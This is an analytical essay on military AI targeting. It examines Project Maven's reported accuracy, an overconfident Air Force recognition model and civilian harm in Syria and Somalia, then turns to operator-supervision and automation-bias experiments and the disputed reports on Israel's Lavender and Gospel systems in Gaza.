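The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg feature. By then developers had trained models on satellite images as well as drone video, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using the models to look for targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* reproduces the feature's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. The software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket launcher destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had found.

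Bloomberg reported that Maven was correct about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and that Maven fell to 30% or less in poor conditions. Other outlets repeated these figures with small differences that affect their meaning. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* says they measure how often soldiers and Maven correctly identify a tank from various types of imaging data, and that Maven falls to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to tests on "objects" and says that the 84% came from analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times calls the figures Pentagon data and puts Maven below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

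The task, then, was to identify military equipment, probably tanks, in images, and the measure was the share of correct identifications. The figures are cited without the number of images, the type of sensor, the time the analysts had or confirmation that analysts and software looked at the same images. It is also unclear whether 60% is recall or precision. If it is recall, Maven misses 40 of every 100 tanks, though an analyst may still find them. If it is precision, 40 of every 100 objects that Maven labels as tanks are something else, which is a more dangerous error for anyone inside them. There is also no figure for analysts in snow. They may do worse in those conditions too, so the gap between them and the software could be wider or narrower than in good weather.

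Training data probably explain much of the drop. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Maven's data emphasised deserts and its success rate fell in other surroundings. In an interview with Jon Bateman, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. Both the environment and the task had therefore changed. The Americans collected more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find things that the Americans could pass on to the Ukrainians. As in 2017, fresh local data helped, but these data became available only after the war had started.

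Maven's 80% figure from 2017 is for people, cars and buildings in drone video from one site, and its 60% figure from 2024 is apparently for tanks in several kinds of imagery. The difference between them is therefore not evidence that Maven's performance declined.

No newer official accuracy figures seem to be public. Military Times was still using the 2024 figures in March 2026. By then, Maven's detections fed a much larger platform, the Maven Smart System. The programme's budget is classified, and Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. Developers have had two years to retrain the models since Bloomberg's report, so the 60% figure is probably out of date, though nobody outside the programme can say by how much.

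Manson describes a more recent result but gives no figure for it. Developers adapted Maven's models to run on board drones and trained them on many images of Chinese ships. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. But fitting the software to many types of drone was difficult, and the effort partly failed.

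Some people in the programme told Manson that such models might still be good enough for a war at sea. If civilian ships had time to leave a declared combat zone, nearly everything left would be hostile, and the software would only have to detect that something was there. This is the base-rate argument again. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the zone is empty of civilians, and software that can't tell one ship from another can't check that. Manson adds that a navy would also have to keep its own vessels safe.

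### Wrong three times in four, and 90% confident

A drop in the success rate does less harm if the software's confidence drops too, because the crew can then see which detections to doubt. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition model whose confidence did not drop when its success rate did. The model was not part of Maven, as far as anyone has reported.

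Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test in which a model first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. The model performed well when conditions were perfect. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its own accuracy at 90%.

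A well-calibrated model that puts 90% confidence on 100 answers gets about 10 of them wrong. This one got about 75 wrong, seven and a half times as many. (Simpson's wording could also mean that the model was highly confident in nine cases out of ten. It was badly overconfident on either reading.)

Confidence scores of this kind measure how strongly a picture matches the patterns a model learned in training. They don't directly measure whether the picture resembles the training pictures. A missile seen from above may happen to match some pattern strongly and get a high score, even though no training picture showed a missile from that angle.

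Operators may rely on these scores to decide what to look at. Floyd said Maven's users could move a slider to set how confident the software had to be before it showed them something. Some wanted only detections at 80% or above, while others might go down to 20% to catch things a person would miss. But if the Air Force model's scores clustered around 90%, an 80% setting would have filtered out almost none of its mistakes, and the high scores would have given crews a reason to trust them. Maven has no public calibration figures, so it is impossible to say whether its confidence fell along with its accuracy in the snow.

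Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, described the general problem to Defense One as "brittleness", which comes from having too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can fill such gaps by filming more pedestrians, but Chinese and Russian missiles are hard to photograph from every angle. Some researchers therefore generate artificial images from real ones.

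Simpson gave round numbers from memory and no sample size. The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result does not show which change lowered accuracy. But the example shows that a model's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book, which Shabibi (2026) draws on in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation.

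A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were driving him home after a day's work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

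If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, and an evaluator scoring Maven on vehicle detection would have counted this as a success. But the label "vehicle" could not show whether the men inside were a threat. The commander had to judge that at night, in the middle of a raid. The published accounts don't reveal what else he knew or how long he had to decide.

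Allen anticipated the difficulty in 2017, when he wrote that the stakes were fairly low if AI only counted cars, but that the same drone data could help decide whether a person was taking part in hostilities and could therefore be attacked. Two years later, at Barisha, a model built to save analysts from counting was used in a decision to fire.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Manson dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. To look for an effect across many strikes, Shabibi's investigation also compares Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after. The first three rows of the table give the figures as reported in Bot Mutiny, and the last row is derived from them.

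| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

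The change in the third row may be due to chance. It compares about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) with about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The counts are also disputed. In 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' running total in *US Forces in Somalia* is 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The two periods in the table add up to at least 104, more than the lower end of that range, presumably because the investigation includes all alleged strikes. Much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so data collection methods may have changed partway through the second period.

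Even perfect counts would not isolate Maven's effect, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Even without new software, looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike.

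A researcher could hold the rules roughly constant by comparing the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months that followed, but the first period is short and the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. Some strikes after December 2017 must have taken place without Maven if, as Kraus reports, operators disconnected the early software. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

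Maven may still have contributed to the rise in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She adds that mistakes there carried lower operational risks, which may have made it an attractive place to try an unreliable model. However, the very low accuracy figures in her book aren't specific to Somalia, so they don't show how accurate Maven was there.

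There is better support for Shabibi's narrower claim that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if Google employees' resistance had not delayed the project. Better image recognition could help a crew notice people it had missed, but at Barisha the software detected what people had missed and, by Barakat's account, two civilians died as a result.

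## Experiments on how much one operator can supervise

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but only about a minute to decide. Researchers have tried to measure how much one person can supervise effectively. The limit depends heavily on whether the person has to direct machines, watch them or judge their answers.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The main field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its teams sent swarms of ground robots and small drones into mock towns at US Army training sites. One team, CCAST, designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). In the final exercise, it had more than 100 vehicles out at once. Julie Adams, a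 computer scientist at Oregon State University who helped lead the team, studied how the operator coped. Her paper with Hamell and Walker, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, launched a prepared mission plan by pressing a button in a virtual-reality interface and did not steer any of the vehicles. For tasks outside the plan, the commander chose a "play", a preset instruction for many robots at once, and adjusted it to the situation as a quarterback would in American football. The commander also had to notice when vehicles lost contact among the buildings and keep the whole deployment safe.

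Software handled most of the remaining work, including arranging replacements for drones with low batteries. A small drone's battery lasts about 20 minutes, and a deployment could last three hours. In a swarm of 100 such drones, a battery would need changing every 12 seconds on average. When a CCAST drone's battery ran low, it requested a replacement, another drone flew out, and the first returned to base. Adams attributes the large number of robots one commander could supervise to behaviour of this kind. If every robot needed the commander once in ten minutes, the commander could give each of 100 robots only six seconds of attention.

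Every ten minutes, Adams asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise the commander also wore body sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate components of workload and then an overall level. The abstract mentions five components, but the paper's conclusions, reprinted in *One person can supervise 'swarm' of 100 unmanned autonomous vehicles* (2024), list four: cognitive, speech, auditory and physical. Separate components are useful because a person can sit still while thinking hard and talking on the radio. The overall level is still an estimate, since a faster pulse, for example, can come from heat or excitement as well as from work.

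The commander's estimated workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, according to the abstract, but the commander still completed the missions. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said the periods of high workload lasted three to five minutes and typically came in very stressful situations, such as a day of 29-mile-an-hour winds, stronger than any the team had flown in before. Workload also rose while the commander adjusted a play, then dropped sharply once the commander issued it. Launching the prepared plan barely changed workload. When asked afterwards, nobody reported having felt unable to continue.

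Short spells of overload can add up if they are frequent. Six four-minute spells would take up 13% of a three-hour shift. Adams argues that sustained overload is what harms performance, which is reasonable for a swarm that can operate unsupervised for four minutes. The argument would be less reassuring for a targeting cell that handles 80 nominations an hour, because about five would arrive during each spell.

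The bigger limit is the number of operators. The final exercise produced data from twelve shifts, eight of them at the urban training site. Even if every shift had a different commander, there would be only twelve, and Adams and colleagues write of "the swarm commander" in the singular. The commander was also a trained member of the team that built the system. The trials therefore show that someone can do the job, but not what share of soldiers could do it or how much training they would need. Nor do they isolate the effect of swarm size, because the weather and the number of vehicles changed between deployments.

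Describing the human role as "one person" also leaves out many other people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work among five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander planned the mission but did not command the swarm directly. Adams also recalls colleagues charging batteries and pulling robots off the field when it started to rain.

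### When the swarm grows or shrinks

An operator's workload can change abruptly when robots fail or new ones arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied this in a controlled setting with 34 online participants, who watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

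In the first study, with 16 people, the swarm had between 4 and 20 drones and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change, but workload did. A swarm of ten tended to feel harder to people who had just watched twelve than to people who had just watched eight. The second study, with 18 people, used jumps of up to 16 drones. After jumps of eight or more, the previous clip's effect on workload faded, but sudden increases lowered accuracy and sudden decreases raised it.

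These effects are small and come from a small sample of civilians, and software can usually detect a missing drone. The study is useful mainly as a warning that average load can be misleading. Two crews may each handle 20 objects on average, but the crew whose load jumps from 8 to 32 will probably miss more than the crew with a steady 20. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately use large changes to clear the feeling of strain that lingers after small decreases. Large increases seem a poor idea for a weapons crew, since the study's results associate them with more mistakes.

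### Who follows bad advice

An operator with time to spare may still accept a wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that ranged from the United States and Sweden to Russia, China and Japan. (The Russian and Chinese samples covered only people in cities.)

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape. They first did five untimed practice rounds and were told their results. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and with features partly or entirely hidden. After most answers, a supposed teammate recommended an identification, and the participant could change or keep their answer. The researchers randomly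 varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had already had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. For comparison, some rounds included no recommendation.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom of it switched 20% of the time, people in the middle 25% and people at the top 16%. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The estimate for the top is less certain than the others because very few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

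Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Self-confidence reduced switching. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

However, switching is not always a sign of automation bias. The advice was sometimes right, and accepting it could be sensible in the hardest rounds, where the picture hid a feature completely. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) during practice, when 50% would be expected by chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence of when people defer to a machine, but weaker evidence of when deferring is a mistake.

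### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there was no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) later checked this by giving the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

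| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of easier trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted for background) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a reviewer, because only wrong advice can mislead anyone. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about one time in twelve, less than half as often as the public did. The public sample therefore overstates how easily a trained group accepts bad advice, at least for this task.

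Kahn and colleagues take the last row as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when the evidence favours it, and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the public. The evidence for this is weak. Random assignment should have made the AI right in about half the trials, so 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct answers. Many of those cadets had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers concede that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. Rejecting correct output is still a real danger, and they cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what they describe as a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system.

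The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly finished its testing, while the label made almost no difference to young people in the public sample. The experimenters had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so a "tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless see the cadets' trust as well judged. The cadets had learned to trust certification, which is a good habit only if the certification applies to the conditions at hand, and certification in the desert would have been little guide to how Maven performs in snow.

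It is unclear how much of the gap comes from West Point's training. The cadets did the experiment three years after the public, and in the meantime chatbots had become familiar to many people. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, although the adjusted figures take practice scores into account. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause.

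Neither group resembles a crew that has worked with the same reliable system for months. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That agrees with Hawley's view of Patriot crews and suggests that 8% could be too low for a cadet who has seen the machine get the last 200 answers right.

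### The arithmetic of review

At 80 items an hour, one reviewer has 45 seconds for each. If a real check takes five minutes, because the reviewer has to find a second source and look at who else is nearby, one reviewer can do 12 an hour. Checking 80 items an hour would then take seven reviewers (80 ÷ 12 = 6.7).

Seven people is a minimum. Together they can check 84 items an hour, which leaves almost no slack, so any burst of nominations creates a queue. If each person takes a ten-minute break every hour, the cell needs eight. Working around the clock in eight-hour shifts then takes 24 people, plus cover for illness and leave.

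Review time is worthwhile only if it helps reviewers catch errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 target nominations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 20 through, and reviewers who catch 20% let 80 through. If both groups approve every correct nomination, their approval rates are 92% and 98%, so a difference of six percentage points can mean four times as many wrong targets approved.

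Suppose the five-minute check catches 80% of errors and the 45-second check catches 20%. (Both rates are invented for the example, and no experiment described here measured them for targeting.) For 1,000 nominations, the five-minute check takes 83 hours of staff time and the 45-second check takes 12.5. The extra 71 hours catch 60 more errors, so removing each additional wrong target takes about 70 minutes. That time is morally justified, but a headquarters that is short of people will be tempted to avoid the longer check.

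### Letting the machine choose what a person checks

One way to avoid overloading operators is to send them only the cases where they can help most. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out how a machine should choose those cases when a person's performance worsens as their workload grows. Canada's defence department helped fund the work.

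The machine first looks at a batch of objects and estimates the probability *p* that each is hostile. It then compares two expected costs. Leaving out the fixed cost of a referral, which their experiment set to zero, and the cost of correct answers, these are:

cost if the machine decides = the smaller of *p* × (cost of a miss) and (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

cost if a person decides = *p* × (1 − recall) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

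The recall and false-alarm rate in the second line are the person's, and both depend on how many objects that person handles. An object's referral index is the first cost minus the second, which is the gain from handing the object to the person. For each possible workload, the machine picks the objects with the highest indices and adds up the gains. It then chooses the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest expected cost in their model.

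Their experiment used a simulated radar screen. Volunteers from the public clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed and altitude, and followed a decision tree to label each one hostile or not. When followed correctly, the tree had a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. Labelling an object took about 12 seconds and a round lasted two minutes, so people could label about ten. The computer labelled the rest at random. With 15 objects, this simple model predicts a recall of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The volunteers' results were fairly close to its predictions.

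The next table applies the formulas to two objects, with the experiment's costs of 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm.

| | 50% likely to be hostile | 5% likely to be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the machine decides | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| Cost if a person with ten objects decides | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Cost if a person with 15 objects decides | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Gain from referral, ten objects | 3.04 | 0.17 |
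| Gain from referral, 15 objects | 1.69 | −1.05 |

A lightly loaded person improves on the machine's results for both the easy object and the doubtful one, but much more for the doubtful one. An overloaded person still helps with the doubtful object but makes the results for the easy one worse. Sending everything to a human as a precaution can therefore increase mistakes.

In a second experiment, Kaza and colleagues compared this policy with blind referral, which sent the person seven randomly chosen objects out of 30 in each round. The informed policy rarely sent more than nine, and its costs were clearly lower across the 14 participants whose data counted. In separate computer simulations, its costs were at least 15% lower than those of blind referral in every set-up. A version that kept the workload constant but still chose the objects carefully did almost as well in the simulations, and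 a steady workload is easier for a real headquarters to plan for.

The human results probably overstate how well operators perform, because Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks. This removed ten of the 28 people in the first experiment. Some may have lost interest, but others may have been unable to keep up with the workload, and a real crew can't exclude operators who fall behind.

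The method also needs the machine's probabilities to be well calibrated. In the experiment they were, because they came from known frequencies. The Air Force model that was right about 25% of the time but estimated 90% would not have referred most of its mistakes to the operator, because its referral indices would have been low for the cases that needed a person.

### Does automation free attention for harder cases?

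Supporters of military AI often answer worries about workload by saying that machines take over routine work and leave people free for difficult judgments. In *"New" Challenges for Future C2*, US Army researchers Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expect future AI systems to let commanders and their staffs make more and better decisions. They present this as a design goal and report no trial of it. They also accept that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control.

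OFFSET supports the reply for routine work such as swapping batteries, where a failed swap soon becomes obvious and the commander has no reason to check each one. Target review is different because a wrong nomination can look just like a right one. Whether automation helps there depends on how well it separates the easy cases from the hard ones. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each of 200 nominations that the machine considers doubtful and accept the other 800 without review.

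| Review of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong | Staff time | Wrong nominations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All, 45 seconds each | 12.5 hours | 80 |
| All, five minutes each | 83 hours | 20 |
| The 200 most doubtful, if they include 80 of the errors | 17 hours | 36 |
| 200 chosen no better than by chance, with 20 of the errors | 17 hours | 84 |

Spending a third more time than the quick review takes cuts the errors that get through by more than half when the machine sorts well. But if its sorting is useless, the same extra time lets more errors through than glancing at everything would. A staff can find out which row applies to it only by also checking a random sample of the 800 that the machine was sure about.

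The reviewers must also keep the saved time. If commanders use it to process 2,000 nominations instead of 1,000, even the well-sorted review takes 33 hours and lets 72 wrong ones pass. That doubles the number of wrongly chosen targets, even though each nomination is as reliable as before.

Supervision also depends on people remaining able to handle hard cases. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, quotes a 2021 National Academies report that drew on decades of research. The report found that people working with automation tend to understand it poorly, perform badly when they have to step in and lose their manual skills. The society wants Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical fields unless developers have tested it in context and built in support for human oversight. The statement is advocacy and adds no new data, but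 it comes from the profession that studies these problems.

The experiments largely did not test the effects of fatigue. OFFSET's shifts lasted up to three hours, the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and Kaza and colleagues let their volunteers rest between rounds to keep tiredness from affecting the results. A reviewer in the sixth week of night shifts might need more than five minutes for a proper check, or might still take five minutes but catch fewer errors. A staffing plan based on results from rested volunteers would not account for either possibility.

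## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Hamas-led armed groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel responded by bombing Gaza and soon needed more targets than its intelligence staff had ready. Israeli officers have told journalists that two programs helped supply them. They said the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggested buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marked people as suspected militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says that Lavender is only a database and that people choose and approve every target. Nobody outside the IDF can fully check either account without access to its systems, as the British defence institute RUSI acknowledged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*.

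### How the tools reportedly fitted together

The Gospel became widely known through +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, in which current and former Israeli intelligence officers described software that produced targets almost automatically. No accuracy figure for the Gospel seems to be public. A building is easier to find than a person because it doesn't move, but its use can change, so an apartment that held a command room last year may now hold only a family.

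The magazine revealed Lavender in April 2024. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Fortune (2024) summarised these accounts but could not verify them. According to the officers, Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (a smaller armed group) had in common, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

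Abraham also identified the commander of Israel's elite intelligence Unit 8200 as the author of a 2021 book that proposed such a machine. The commander wanted it to remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. His examples of useful clues included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. An officer approved the person as a target, the tool reported that he was home, and aircraft bombed the house. Lavender can mark a man who isn't a militant, and even when it is right about the man, the tracking can be wrong about where he is.

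Human Rights Watch (2024) examined these three tools and a fourth, which used mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. It concluded that all four relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### From a score to a list

Someone has to choose a threshold before a score of 74 can make anybody a target, as with an image detector. Everyone who scores above the threshold goes on the list. The table uses invented numbers.

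| Score | People with that score | Real militants among them | Length of the list if the threshold is at the bottom of this band | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 70–79 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the list from 20,000 to 40,000 names, but the number of wrong names rises sixfold, from 2,000 to 12,000. The added people have less in common with known militants, and half of them aren't militants, because many more civilians resemble a militant slightly than closely.

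Now suppose that staff check a random sample when the threshold is 80 and correctly find an error rate of 10%. If a commander later lowers the threshold to 70 but keeps quoting the 10%, which was measured on the shorter list, he will expect 4,000 wrong names on the longer list when there are actually 12,000.

Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked kept changing with the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that it peaked at 37,000. When the definition was broader, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence workers. The public accounts don't reveal the thresholds, when they changed or whether anyone drew a new sample each time.

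### 37,000 people, 10% and 20 seconds

According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They concluded it was right about 90% of the time, and the IDF then approved it for wide use, as Ynet also reports.

If the same error rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. There is no public count of how many of the 37,000 the IDF attacked, so this figure is not a death toll. It is also uncertain because the error rate comes from a sample. If the sample covered 300 people, for instance, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 7% to 13%, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked.

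The base-rate effect applies here too. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that the software wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600, yet 10% of the people on its list would be there by mistake.

The 10% error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, presumably against other intelligence, which could contain the same mistakes as the data Lavender used. An affiliated person may be a fighter, a clerk or a policeman. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data had included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such people as correct. If 900 of 1,000 marked people meet the loose definition but 90 of those have no fighting role, a definition that requires a fighting role raises the error rate to 19% for the same software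 and list.

An officer's review was supposed to catch Lavender's mistakes. The officers said that during the first weeks they had general permission to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was male.

The 20-second check that a target is male catches only women who were marked by mistake. If women were a fifth of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, the check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 men, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 8%. It would miss a male teacher with the same name as a fighter. A longer check could catch him, but 37,000 reviews at five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours of staff time, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each.

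The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own routine early in the war. Later versions make broader claims. For example, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a hostile summary of a recent +972 essay by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives 20 seconds as the army's average. No public measurement supports an average.

### The Israeli account

The IDF responded in April 2024 with a statement to the Guardian, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it contains up-to-date information on militants and is not a list of people the IDF may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to verify independently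 that each target meets the legal definition, and require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor (2026) released *‘NAZA’*, a documentary produced by the Guardian and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, mostly from intelligence. One, apparently a developer of Lavender, puts the system's margin of error at 15% and says it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports this testimony and serious criticisms of the film.

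Taken literally, 15% of those numbers is 9,000 to 10,500 phones. This count can't be compared directly with the 37,000 people, because one person may use two phones. The interviewee does say that Lavender recommended thousands of people who were not members, which agrees with the earlier estimate of 3,700. But this is weak confirmation, because Abraham reported both figures and the same people may have supplied them.

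The Times of Israel objects that the film rarely identifies a speaker's role and offers no independent evidence for several serious claims. The film's English subtitles also make some testimony stronger than the original words. For example, they turn a remark that a man and his family are at home into a prediction that they will die. The filmmakers did not ask the IDF for comment before the film came out. On 11 September the IDF added that nobody could verify whether the speakers had served in the army.

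The IDF published a 10-page response on 1 October after one of its representatives saw the film. It insisted that AI "has never independently selected targets", as the newspaper's military correspondent Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. According to the IDF, only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. It also says an entry in Lavender cannot by itself establish that someone is a target.

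A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* describes five stages:

1. Analysts compile intelligence from several sources, and an intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to put the target forward.
2. Different people plan the strike.
3. Legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan.
4. A commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back.
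5. The commander may reconsider when new information arrives.

(An official quoted in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) counted seven stages, perhaps by dividing the same process more finely.) If all strikes went through every stage, one officer's 20-second look early in the process would matter much less. The IDF argues that the film's witnesses mostly saw only the beginning of the process and mistook it for the decision.

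The Guardian disputes that, saying in a reply quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that some participants had worked in operations and final authorisation. It also told Arab News, in *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, that its reporters had seen leaked classified documents and interviewed senior commanders who authorised strikes. According to the Guardian, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press have since confirmed that the IDF used AI-driven systems and loosened its safeguards. Such reports make the general picture more credible, but they don't confirm the 10% or 20-second figures.

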